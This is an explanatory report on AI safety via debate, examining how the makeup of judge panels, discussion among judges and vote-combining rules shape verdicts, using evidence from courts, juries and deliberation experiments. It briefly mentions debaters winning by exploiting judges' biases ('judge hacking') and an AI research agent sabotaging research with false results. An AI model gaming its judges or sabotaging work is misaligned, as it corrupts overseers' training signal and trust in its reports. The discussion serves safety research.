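# Who judges the debate: panel composition, discussion among judges and the combining of their votes

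## What does it mean for a debate verdict to follow the judges' identity?

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to the same question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. The developer then uses the verdict to train both systems, rewarding the winner and penalizing the loser, so over many debates they learn to argue in whatever way persuades the judge. A developer who wants a more reliable verdict can seat several judges on a panel and combine their votes, though Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier debate experiments relied on one judge per debate.

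On many questions it hardly matters which competent person judges the debate, but on moral and political questions it may matter a great deal, because the judges may already belong to one of the two sides. If most of a panel belongs to the same side, its verdict may reflect who the judges are more than the arguments, and the developer will be training AI systems on that verdict. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from research on courts, juries and discussion groups rather than on AI.

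### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic rules of debate. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge, told to favour whichever system said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one system's gain is the other's loss.

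Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this without knowing about passports beforehand or hearing every consideration for and against both places. If both systems are strong enough to pick their best line of argument, one short exchange is evidence about the whole tree of arguments they might have made. All of this depends on telling a lie being harder than refuting one, an assumption that Irving and colleagues state openly and leave for experiments to test.

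Human judging is slow and expensive, so one proposal is to train another model, called a reward predictor, to imitate human verdicts and score most of the debates. The predictor would presumably learn any bias among the human judges and apply it to debates that no person reads.

An argument that an AI system is safe could depend on these verdicts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research agent inside an AI company will not sabotage the company's research, for example by producing false results. One of its four main claims is that a system which plays the debate game well is mostly honest, and this can hold only if the judges reward honesty.

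### Questions without an answer key

Irving and colleagues first tried the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The researchers could calculate both figures because every image was labeled with the correct digit.

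The question of whether a city should ban its residents from carrying concealed handguns has no known correct answer against which to check a verdict. Part of the question is factual, since a ban may raise or lower crime, but the rest concerns how much weight to give safety and liberty. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers want debate for problems that have no other source of truth, because if they had such a source they would train on it directly. Without one, they cannot measure whether debate produced the correct answer. Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions whose answer the experimenters know and the judge does not, then working up to questions of value. They still expect people and cultures to disagree about which actions are good, however long everyone reflects.

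The missing answer key is more of a worry because judges already hold views on such questions. In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised concerns about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. They asked whether any reply could change the judge's mind if the other system opened with a falsehood the judge already believed. They thought one could reasonably accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would shift "initially wrong moral sentiments". *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied debates on subjective questions judged by an AI model. It reports that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role, which gives that doubt some support.

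Training can make this worse. Irving and Askell compare debate to an amplifier. A judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out may reach less biased verdicts through debate than she could alone, but if she enjoys hearing her bias confirmed, the debaters have a reason to confirm it and will get better at doing so. This is a case of what researchers call judge hacking, where a system wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by having the better case.

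### Evidence that threatens a group

Besides her private opinions, a judge holds beliefs that mark her as a member of a party, a church or a movement, and giving those up harms her standing with other members. Identity-protective cognition means weighing evidence so as to keep such beliefs. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain it by incentives. A citizen who is wrong about climate change suffers no harm from her mistake, since her vote and her purchases are too small to alter the outcome. If she breaks with her friends on the subject, she may lose their trust and perhaps even economic opportunities. It therefore makes a kind of sense for her to read the evidence in her group's favour, and skill at reasoning helps her do so.

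Kahan and colleagues tested the last point on 1,111 American adults. Each saw a small table of results from a fictional experiment. Some tables showed whether a new cream had made skin rashes better or worse, and others showed how a ban on carrying concealed handguns had affected crime. Reading the table correctly required comparing two ratios, and the researchers chose numbers for which the usual shortcuts gave the wrong answer. People who were good with numbers did substantially better than the rest on the skin cream table. Answers about the handgun ban divided along political lines, and the most numerate subjects were more divided than the others. So a developer who recruits cleverer judges to fix the problem may make it worse.

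The same researchers stress that few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans do not divide into opposing groups over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on such questions people who reason better give more accurate answers.

Psychologists dispute whether partisan patterns of this kind show motivated reasoning or honest differences in prior belief. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) explains that the two are hard to tell apart, because someone who wants a claim to be true and someone with real grounds for believing it respond to new information in similar ways. Prior knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. In an experiment described in *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (Association for Psychological Science), Tyler Hubeny and his colleagues randomly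 assigned Americans to "Team Spain" or "Team Greece", and the subjects still more readily accepted claims that flattered their own team. A developer designing a panel can leave the cause open at first, because a judge's group partly predicts her vote under either account.

### Who may judge, whether they talk, how their votes count

A developer who seats more than one judge has three decisions to make, and can change any of them while leaving the others alone.

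The judge pool is the set of people or models recruited as possible judges, and the panel is the handful drawn from it to decide one debate. Even a perfectly balanced pool will sometimes produce a lopsided panel.

Deliberation is discussion among the judges before the final vote. Little and Nunnari's experiments suggest a reason to decide separately whether to allow it. In their first study, people only evaluated American ballot proposals. Some learned which party backed a proposal before they read reasons for and against it, and others learned this afterwards. If people bend evidence to suit their party, the endorsement should affect them more when it comes first, but the researchers found no sign of this. In the second study, people had to argue for or against a proposal, on a side assigned at random. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, the ones arguing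 in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than the ones arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. A judge who reads a debate and votes alone resembles the people in the first study, while one who has to defend her vote to colleagues is closer to those in the second. Discussion might therefore bring out a bias that doesn't affect judges who vote alone. It also exposes each judge to reasons she would not have thought of, and these two studies don't show which effect is larger on a panel.

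The aggregation rule combines the judges' separate votes into one verdict. If two judges vote yes and one votes no, the verdict is yes under majority rule, but there is no verdict under a unanimity rule. Other rules count groups of judges instead of individual judges.

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, listed a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as a possible remedy for belief bias. Irving and Askell asked social scientists to study whether teams judge better when individuals are not good enough, and whether it is stronger to count votes or to have several people talk an answer through. They also drew a warning from Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters judge independently. If each voter is more likely right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. But if each is more likely wrong than right, adding voters makes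 the majority more likely to be wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists research problems it would like others to work on in its *Cognitive Science* agenda. It asks whether pooling several human raters' answers, weighted by their confidence, would improve the training of AI systems, and whether letting raters discuss their preferences before they rate would do so. For these problems, AISI assumes that an AI system's output has a quality that somebody could in theory know, even if no rater can see it at the time. That assumption is fair for computer code but disputed for the handgun ban, so "improvement" has no agreed meaning there. A developer can still measure whether the verdict changes when the judges do.

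### The composition effect

The composition effect is the change in the probability of a verdict when the panel's membership changes and the debate stays the same. Researchers can measure it without knowing the correct verdict, so its size doesn't show which group of judges is right.

An invented case shows how much the verdict can depend on the judges' identity. Suppose the judges come from two opposed groups, A and B, and members of A would like the claim under debate to be true. After reading the same transcript, 80% of A judges and 30% of B judges vote yes. Three judges vote without conferring, the majority decides, and votes within each group are statistically independent.

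| Panel | How a majority for yes can arise | Probability of a yes verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three A | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 89.6% |
| Two A, one B | 0.8² + (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) × 0.3 | 73.6% |
| One A, two B | 0.8 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.2 × 0.3² | 42.6% |
| Three B | 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 | 21.6% |

The second row, for instance, adds up two cases. Either both A judges vote yes, and the B judge cannot change the outcome, or only one does and the B judge also votes yes.

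Every row concerns the same arguments. Yet replacing one B judge with an A judge on a mixed panel, so that A goes from one seat to two, raises the chance of a yes by 31 points, from 42.6% to 73.6%, which turns a probable no into a probable yes. A single vote matters only when the other two judges disagree, and one A judge and one B judge disagree 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). In those cases the replacement raises the chance of a yes by 50 points, from 30% to 80%, and 62% of 50 is 31. Majority voting also widens the gap between the groups, from 50 points between individual judges to 68 points between a panel of three A judges and a panel of three B judges.

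Adding more randomly drawn judges doesn't correct a lean in the pool, because a larger panel tends to reflect the pool more closely. Suppose the developer draws judges at random from a pool that is 60% A. A holds the majority 65% of the time with three judges, 73% with nine, and about 98% with 101.

A judge drawn from this pool votes yes 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), which happens to equal A's share of the pool, so the chance of a yes verdict is also 65% with three judges and 73% with nine. If the developer had recruited elsewhere and the pool were only 20% A, a judge would vote yes 40% of the time, and the chance of a yes verdict would be 35% with three judges and 27% with nine. For the same debate, the chance of a yes verdict therefore differs between the two pools by about 30 points with three judges and 47 points with nine. This follows the logic of Condorcet's theorem, except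 that the larger panel is more likely to reach the verdict most of the pool would give, whether or not that verdict is correct.

On a nine-judge panel, replacing one judge so that A holds five seats instead of four moves the verdict by about 15 points, compared with 31 on a smaller panel. A larger panel's verdict therefore depends less on which judges happen to be drawn and more on where the developer chooses to recruit them.

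### Random error and ordinary disagreement

Panels also contradict one another for reasons unrelated to the judges' groups. Judges get tired and misread sentences, and AISI lists limited attention among the causes of rater error. Suppose every judge in a pool, A or B, votes yes 60% of the time. A three-judge panel from this pool says yes 65% of the time, and two panels hearing the same debate will often disagree. Replacing an A judge with a B judge doesn't change the chance of a yes verdict, so the composition effect is zero. Both percentages are the same as in the divided pool above, so a developer who records only the verdicts of randomly drawn panels cannot tell random error from dependence on identity. She has to know which group each judge belongs to, as Rahman and colleagues (2025) did in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, when they recruited judges with either mainstream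 or sceptical views on COVID-19. The distinction matters because adding judges reduces the effect of random error on the verdict, provided the judges err independently and are right more often than wrong, but only makes the divided pool's verdict more predictable.

Two people can hear all the evidence and arguments about a handgun ban and still disagree, because one cares more about safety and the other about being left alone. This ordinary disagreement occurs within groups as well as between them; in the example, a fifth of the A judges vote no. It produces a composition effect only to the extent that it lines up with group membership. If the same share of A judges and B judges put safety first, a panel may be bitterly split, but its verdict will not depend on how many seats each group holds.

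Even a split that lines up with the groups may have a cause other than identity. Perhaps A judges are easily convinced and vote yes to most things. Kahan and colleagues' experiment includes a check for this. They kept the numbers in their table fixed and swapped the column headings, so that identical data supported the opposite conclusion. A developer can do something similar with debates by changing which group's favoured claim the arguments support, while keeping the strength of the arguments as equal as possible. Judges who are merely easy to convince will still vote yes, whereas if the votes follow identity, the 80% and the 30% will change places.

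## How much do verdicts in real courts depend on who sits on the panel?

Groups A and B had invented voting rates, but real ones are available from courts. No court tries the same case before two panels, so nobody can observe how a panel's composition affects the verdict in a single dispute. But many courts assign jurors or judges to cases more or less at random, so over hundreds of cases each kind of panel receives much the same mixture of strong and weak claims. If some kinds of panel still rule differently, the likely cause is the people sitting on them.

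### Juries and lay judges

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) compares verdicts in Florida felony trials from 2000 to 2010 by the racial make-up of the jury pool, the group of people called to court. Juries formed from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, but this gap disappeared when the pool included at least one black person. The study compares pools because their racial make-up varies by chance from day to day. In American criminal trials, lawyers can remove candidates before the jury sits, so a simple comparison of juries with and without black members may measure the lawyers' choices as much as the jurors'. A black person in the pool did not necessarily join the jury, so part of the effect may come from whom the lawyers chose to remove.

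For political questions, a developer would learn more from jurors' parties than from their race. Party is unusually easy to observe in Swedish courts, where political parties nominate the lay judges (*nämndemän*) who decide criminal cases alongside a professional judge. In *Politics in the Courtroom*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2019) studied the Gothenburg District Court, which assigns lay judges to cases at random. The court convicted young defendants, and defendants with distinctly Arabic-sounding names, substantially more often when the panel included lay judges from the far-right Sweden Democrats. In cases with a female victim, it convicted markedly more often when the panel included lay judges from the far-left, feminist Left Party.

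This is hard to explain by some parties nominating harsher people, because the party whose nominees raised convictions varied with the kind of case. Anwar and colleagues also found that lay judges from both extremes drew the votes of more centrist colleagues towards their own positions, so one seat could affect more than one vote.

### White jurors on mixed juries

Court records contain little about what jurors think before they confer. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, used mock juries to find out. He recruited 200 adults in Michigan, most of them on jury duty, and formed 29 juries of six. Fourteen were all white, and fifteen had four white and two black members. Everyone watched a 30-minute summary of a real trial in which prosecutors accused a black man of sexual assault. Neither victim could identify the attacker's face, and hair and semen from the scene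 were consistent with the defendant's but not a definite match.

The jurors sat around one table from the start, so each could see who the others were. Each privately recorded a verdict before any discussion. In the all-white groups, 50.5% of jurors voted guilty. In the mixed groups, 33.8% of the white jurors and 23.3% of the black jurors did. White jurors in both kinds of group had heard the same evidence, and those in the mixed groups had not yet heard any arguments from black jurors.

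More than half of the 20-point difference in guilty votes between all-white and mixed groups came from white jurors voting differently in mixed groups, and the rest came from the change in who held the seats. If white jurors had voted guilty 50.5% of the time in both kinds of group, seating black jurors in some of the places would have lowered the overall share of guilty votes to about 42%. The actual share in mixed groups was 30.7%.

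White jurors also behaved differently during the discussion. In mixed groups, each raised an average of 5.3 new facts about the case, compared with 4.3 in all-white groups, and made 0.7 factual errors instead of 1.2. In all five all-white groups where somebody mentioned racism, another juror objected that it was irrelevant. This happened in only two of the nine mixed groups where the subject came up. Black jurors may have prompted some of the white jurors' contributions, so the private votes, cast before the discussion, are clearer evidence.

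Sommers suspects that sitting with black jurors reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice, or that white jurors expected to have to justify themselves to a more varied group, but he measured neither motive. His experiment also cannot settle whether mixed juries reach different verdicts, because only one of the 29 juries convicted. Sixteen acquitted and twelve had not agreed after an hour.

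If a developer has her judges vote without conferring, Sommers's result suggests that each vote is unaffected by the rest of the panel only if the judges don't know who else is judging. It would be rash to predict which way that knowledge would move them, because many white Americans want to avoid appearing prejudiced against black people, but few members of a political party worry about appearing prejudiced against the other one.

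### Three-judge panels on American appeals courts

The most detailed figures come from the twelve federal courts of appeals, known as circuits, which rank between the trial courts and the Supreme Court. Three judges hear each case and decide it by majority, and each circuit assigns its judges to panels at random. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) collected 4,958 published decisions, containing 14,874 votes, on thirteen topics where they expected politics to matter. They classified each judge by the party of the appointing president and each vote as liberal or conservative.

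| Panel | Average of 13 topics | Sex discrimination | Affirmative action | Abortion | Capital punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 31% | 37% | 53% | 18% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% | 38% | 50% | 51% | 22% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% | 49% | 83% | 62% | 38% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 75% | 85% | 78% | 33% |

The percentages are shares of liberal rulings, such as rulings for the employee in a sex discrimination case or for the defendant in a capital case. Giving Democratic appointees two seats on a panel instead of one raised the share by 11 points on average. That is well short of the 31 points in the invented example, where the two groups disagreed much more. But which judges heard a case still mattered a good deal to the people in it. Employees alleging sex discrimination won 31% of the time before three Republican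 appointees and 75% of the time before three Democratic ones.

Going from two Democratic appointees to three raised the employee's chances from 49% to 75%. This is odd, because two judges already have enough votes to decide the case. A majority seems to behave differently when the panel has no appointee of the other party.

Individual votes followed the same pattern. Outside three topics where the two parties' appointees hardly differed, a Republican appointee cast a liberal vote 30% of the time when sitting with two other Republican appointees, 35% with one colleague from each party, and 44% with two Democratic appointees. For a Democratic appointee, the figures were 45%, 51% and 63%. A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic ones voted about as liberally as a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones.

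As in the invented example, majority voting alone would produce some of the gap between panels, and Sunstein and colleagues checked how much. On the ten topics where panel composition made a difference, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. If judges voted at those rates regardless of who sat with them, the calculation used for groups A and B would give the figures in the middle column.

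| Panel | Expected without influence from colleagues | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 27% | 29% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 34% | 36% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 42% | 49% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 50% | 64% |

The expected gap between the top and bottom rows is 23 points, and the observed gap is 35. The calculation is crude because it gives every case in a topic the same chance of a liberal vote, but allowing for strong and weak cases would not explain the difference. If three independent judges each vote yes with probability *p*, the majority votes yes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which never rises more than 1.5 times as fast as *p*. A 16-point gap between judges could therefore produce a gap of at most 24 points between panels, provided the Democratic appointees are at least as likely as the Republican ones to vote liberal in every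 case. At least 11 points of the observed gap must therefore come from something other than counting independent votes.

Appeals judges never vote alone, so the 34% and the 50% already include whatever influence the judges had on one another, and nobody knows how far apart they would be without colleagues. A developer running debates can avoid this problem by recording each judge's private vote before the panel meets.

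The pool of judges also differs from circuit to circuit, and random assignment within a circuit does not even out these differences. Circuits with more Democratic appointees in 2002 tended to produce more liberal votes (a correlation of 0.59). A litigant with some choice about where to sue can take advantage of this. A civil rights plaintiff, for example, would rather file in the Ninth Circuit, one of the most liberal, than in the Fifth.

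### Precedent, professional habit and a rough label

Unlike the people a developer might recruit, these judges share a legal training and must follow the Supreme Court's precedents, and presidents and senators have usually kept anyone with extreme views off the bench. Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues (2006) name as one of their main findings that the law constrains judges even in hard cases (*Studying Judges with Numbers*, the opening chapter of *Are Judges Political?*, the book that grew out of this research). Over all thirteen topics, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%, so about half the votes of Democratic appointees were conservative. Judges of a debate over whether a city should ban concealed handguns have no precedent to follow, and those drawn from the public have had no professional training in setting their views aside. Their votes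 could easily differ more between political groups.

The party of the appointing president is also a rough label for what a judge believes, since presidents of both parties sometimes appoint moderates. Errors of this kind usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so a better measure of ideology would probably show a wider gap between judges. But the sample would exaggerate the role of party in the courts' work as a whole, because Sunstein and colleagues chose contested topics and used only published decisions, leaving out the easy cases that courts usually settle in unpublished ones. Their figures describe hard and politically charged cases, which are the ones most like a debate on a political question.

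Even on the chosen topics, the researchers often guessed wrong about where party would matter. They found no significant difference between Republican and Democratic appointees in criminal appeals from three circuits with a reputation for bitter ideological splits. They also found none in cases where property owners claimed that a government measure had taken their property without compensation. When litigants argued that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce, Republican appointees voted to uphold the law 95% of the time and Democratic appointees 99%. In cases about a constitutional clause protecting contracts, the researchers expected Republican appointees to favor the challengers more, but Democratic appointees voted for them slightly more often.

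Not every kind of group membership predicted votes. In sexual harassment cases, female judges were no more likely than male judges to side with the plaintiff, but votes differed by 15 points depending on the appointing party. A developer who balances panels by sex, or by another easily observed trait, may therefore leave them unbalanced on the trait that affects the verdict. It is safer to measure which groups vote differently on a question before deciding what to balance.

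### Why a judge's vote moves with her colleagues

Judges discuss their cases in private, so researchers have to work out from votes alone why a Democratic appointee votes more conservatively when she sits with two Republican appointees. She may have changed her mind. If both her colleagues think a government programme is unconstitutional, most of the arguments she hears will support that view, and the fact that two experienced lawyers agree is some evidence that they are right.

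A Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees may also disagree and keep quiet. A dissent takes time to write, seldom changes the result, and can strain relations with colleagues she will work with for years. According to Sunstein and colleagues, lawyers who know the appeals courts describe an implicit bargain under which judges don't dissent from one another's opinions unless they disagree very strongly. The two Republican appointees may also tone down the written opinion to get her signature, and a count of votes would not capture that concession.

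Persuasion and reluctance to dissent both explain why one judge gives way to two. *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, 1998) focuses more on why the two in the majority might restrain themselves because of the third. If they are tempted to stretch the law to reach the result they prefer, a colleague from the other party can threaten to point this out in a dissent, which might prompt the full circuit or the Supreme Court to take up the case. On this account, the majority may follow the law more closely because the colleague is a potential whistleblower.

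This would help to explain the jump from 49% to 75% in sex discrimination cases, since a panel of three Democratic appointees has no potential whistleblower. Persuasion would also explain it, because such a panel may have nobody to argue the employer's side. Group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme in their existing views after discussion, would explain it too.

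*Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* tests some of these accounts on votes in sex discrimination cases. It reports no sign that judges were trying to bring about or avoid review by the Supreme Court. On mixed panels, however, the votes of both the lone judge and her two colleagues depended on which side the rest of the circuit was likely to agree with. Neither persuasion nor courtesy among the three judges would predict this, since both depend only on who is on the panel. The whistleblower account fits better, although the judges appear to have in mind their own circuit, whose full membership can rehear a case, rather than the Supreme Court, which takes few cases.

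The Swedish votes help to distinguish persuasion from reluctance to dissent, and Anwar and colleagues found signs of both. Some lay judges influenced the opinions of those closest to them, in ways that could change the verdict. Others switched sides only when their vote no longer mattered, so that the court could announce a unanimous decision. Such a switch does not change the verdict but hides a disagreement, which would mislead a developer who treats a unanimous panel as more trustworthy than a split one.

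The explanations also differ in how well they would apply to AI debates. Judges recruited for an afternoon will never have to work together again, so they have less reason to avoid conflict, although people do give way to a unanimous group of strangers in experiments. Judges can persuade one another without any outside review, but a lone judge could do little to restrain the others by threatening exposure unless somebody outside the panel could read her dissent and overturn the verdict.

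### Abortion and capital punishment

On two topics, abortion and capital punishment, judges divided by party, but Sunstein and colleagues found no sign that the other judges on a panel influenced how they voted. In abortion cases, Democratic appointees took the pro-choice side 70% of the time and Republican appointees 49%. The rate for Democratic appointees was 68% when they sat with two Republican appointees and 73% when they sat with two other Democratic appointees. For Republican appointees, it was 50% with two other Republican appointees and 53% with two Democratic appointees. In capital cases, Republican appointees voted for the defendant 19% of the time on all-Republican panels and 24% when they sat with two Democratic appointees. Democratic appointees did so 37% of the time on all-Democratic panels and 40% when they sat with two Republican appointees.

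The researchers argue that judges hold such firm convictions on these subjects that neither their colleagues' arguments nor the discomfort of dissent can shift them. They add that colleagues may know how deeply a judge feels about abortion and so take no offence when she dissents. This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the judges how strongly they felt, and the researchers inferred the strength of the convictions partly from the voting pattern they were trying to explain.

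The samples are also small. The 101 abortion cases produced 303 votes, or about 50 for each pairing of a judge's party with one of the three combinations of colleagues. With so few votes, chance alone would often produce a difference of nine or ten points between two combinations. Across all thirteen topics, the average effect of having two Democratic instead of two Republican colleagues was only 14 points, so an effect of that size might have gone unnoticed in the abortion cases. There were more capital cases (181), and the lack of any consistent pattern in them makes it more likely that the exception is real. The safest conclusion is that colleagues had less influence on these subjects than on most others, and possibly none.

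Even when judges don't influence one another, the verdict depends on who sits on the panel, because that determines whose convictions are counted. Panels of three Republican appointees reached pro-choice results in 53% of abortion cases, and panels of three Democratic appointees in 78%. That 25-point gap is only slightly wider than the 21-point gap between individual Republican and Democratic appointees, and vote counting could account for it. In capital cases, the gap was 15 points between the two kinds of panel and 22 points between individual judges.

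A moral question put to an AI debate may well resemble these cases. Judges with firm convictions about abortion, or about when a state may kill, are unlikely to drop them because a stranger on the panel disagrees. If so, discussion would do little to make a like-minded panel more extreme, and one added dissenter would hardly restrain it. In the abortion cases, the pro-choice side did no better before two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee than before three Republican appointees. Mixing the panel would then mainly change how many votes each group holds, which the developer controls by choosing the pool of judges and the rule for combining votes.

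Colleagues do influence judges' votes on some other moral questions. Affirmative action is as much a matter of justice as capital punishment, yet Republican appointees upheld affirmative action programmes 37% of the time on all-Republican panels and 65% when outnumbered. Outnumbered judges also shifted a good deal in discrimination cases, which raise moral questions too. The influence of colleagues seems to depend on how settled a judge's mind is before she hears the case. A developer can find that out by asking her beforehand how sure she is and how much the question matters to her.

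These cases also give reason to doubt that debate will close the gap between judges with opposed views. Lawyers for both sides normally argue an appeal, in writing and often in person, before judges trained to weigh arguments. Democratic and Republican appointees still ended up 21 points apart on abortion and 22 on capital punishment. They may have started further apart, since no one recorded their views before the arguments began. But if two advocates and a shared body of law left a gap that large among professionals, a developer has little reason to expect two AI debaters to close it among people who have no shared body of law.

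## What happens when like-minded judges confer?

On the American appeals courts, panels of three judges from the same party ruled further towards that party's side than independent votes would predict. Discussion may have caused this, but courts do not record what judges thought before they conferred. Experimenters can measure how discussion changes people's views by asking for those views in private, letting people talk to others who lean the same way, and then asking again.

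### What counts as group polarization

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also led the appeals court research, called group polarization "a striking empirical regularity" in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). Polarization is easy to confuse with convergence, where the members' views become more alike. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish polarization, where the group's mean moves closer to the end of the scale it already leaned towards, from convergence, which they call homogenization, where the variance of the members' views falls.

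Suppose four judges rate their support for a handgun ban from 0 to 10 and give it 5, 7, 8 and 9, an average of 7.25. If discussion brings all of them to 7.25, they have converged without polarizing. If each moves up a point, to 6, 8, 9 and 10, they have polarized but remain as far apart as before. If they all settle on 8, they have done both.

In everyday use, polarization usually means that two opposed groups move apart. This happens if each group polarizes in its own direction, but also if supporters of the ban go from 7 to 9 while opponents stay at 3. If discussion makes both groups more favourable to the ban, the supporters have polarized and the opponents have moderated, but the distance between them may not have changed.

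Polarization doesn't always change a yes-or-no verdict. Judges who rated the ban 7, 8 and 9 would have voted yes anyway. Polarization matters more when a judge starts out undecided, like the one who rated the ban 5. It also matters more when the aggregation rule requires more than a bare majority, or when the developer rewards the debaters according to how strongly the judges favour each side.

### Why discussion might push a group outwards

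One explanation is that a like-minded group knows more arguments for its own side than for the other. Suppose three judges lean towards yes, and each knows two reasons for yes that the others haven't thought of, while all three know the same single reason for no. Before they talk, each weighs two reasons against one. Afterwards, each weighs six against one and has good cause to become surer. None of them has reasoned badly, though they would be wrong to treat their pooled reasons as a fair sample of all the reasons there are.

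People also compare themselves with others. A judge may want her colleagues to think well of her, and if they all admire concern for public safety, she will want to seem at least as concerned as they are. Before the discussion she can only guess where they stand. When she learns that they favour the ban as much as she does, or more, she supports it more strongly to match them or go slightly further. If everyone does the same, average support for the ban rises even if nobody has heard a new reason for it.

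In a third account, judges move towards the group's most typical member, who need not hold the average view. The judges at 5, 7, 8 and 9, for example, might see themselves as one side in a dispute with opponents at about 2. The judges at 7 and 8 are equally close to the rest of their group, at an average distance of 1.67 points. But the judge at 8 is further from the opponents, so she better represents what sets her group apart. If the others take her as their model, the average rises from 7.25 to 8 and the group becomes more uniform.

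To separate these accounts, psychologists have tested whether comparison alone is enough to shift people's views by letting them learn one another's positions without hearing any reasons. They have tested arguments alone by letting people hear reasons without knowing who holds which position. Daniel Isenberg reviewed such experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes contribute, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. Evidence for the typical-member account includes Eun-Ju Lee's 2007 finding that people who identified more with their group also polarized more when they communicated by computer. That finding is a correlation, and people may well identify more with a group because they agree with it.

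### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They formed ten groups, usually of about six people, each drawn from only one city. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each person stated an opinion anonymously before and after the discussion.

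The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. The groups polarized, and the two cities moved further apart. Opinions also became significantly less varied within the liberal and conservative groups (*When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, 2010).

The final statements were anonymous, so people had either changed their minds or still felt the group's pressure, rather than just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear. A developer who has judges confer and then vote in secret therefore can't assume that secrecy will restore their original opinions.

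The experiment was small, with 63 people in ten groups. People in the same discussion influence one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number questioned separately. Every group was like-minded, so there were no mixed groups for comparison. But the topics were much like those a developer might choose for an AI debate, and the participants were members of the public with no professional training in judging, like judges recruited for an afternoon.

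### Juries that set a sum of money

Jurors from different political parties can lean the same way on a case because its facts anger most of them. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied this with over 500 mock juries, made up of more than 3,000 jury-eligible citizens. The jurors considered punitive damages, money a defendant must pay as punishment on top of compensation for the harm. Each juror judged the case privately before the jury discussed it.

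The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount the median juror had favoured beforehand. *Deliberating About Dollars* attributes the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When juries instead rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones, which is ordinary group polarization rather than a general upward shift.

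This contrast helps separate the mechanisms. If jurors had only been keeping pace with one another, it is hard to see why the effect should depend on whether they answered in dollars or on a rating scale. An imbalance in the available arguments explains it better, since jurors can always argue that a large company will not notice a small fine. However, the researchers inferred this imbalance from the pattern of awards, so it is an explanation of the rise, not a separate finding.

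Discussion also made the awards less predictable. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman found that juries were more erratic than individual jurors, although group discussion ought to bring some of the benefit of averaging. If six jurors each name an amount independently, the standard deviation of their average is smaller than that of a single juror's amount by a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.4. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book on some twenty experiments from this line of research. One result is that jurors broadly agree about how reprehensible a defendant's conduct was but still set very different awards.

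Dollar awards have no upper limit, so a jury that grows angrier can greatly increase its award. Scores in an AI debate could escalate in the same way if a developer asks judges to rate each debater on an open-ended scale, though not if judges only name the winner. With an open-ended scale, the developer would probably get more consistent scores by averaging the judges' private scores than by asking the panel to agree on a number.

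### Moderated groups in Finland

In the Colorado groups, like-minded people simply talked. Organizers of citizens' forums usually also provide balanced information and give each group a moderator and rules. In spring 2012, political scientists in Finland tested whether like-minded groups still polarize under those conditions. They surveyed a random sample of 12,000 adults around the city of Turku about immigration and excluded those with moderate views. They randomly assigned volunteers from each side to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only filled in questionnaires.

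The 207 people who came to the discussions first heard a briefing that covered basic facts but left out disputed matters such as crime and unemployment. They then talked in groups of about eight for a little over three hours. A moderator read out rules about giving reasons, respecting other people's opinions and staying open to them.

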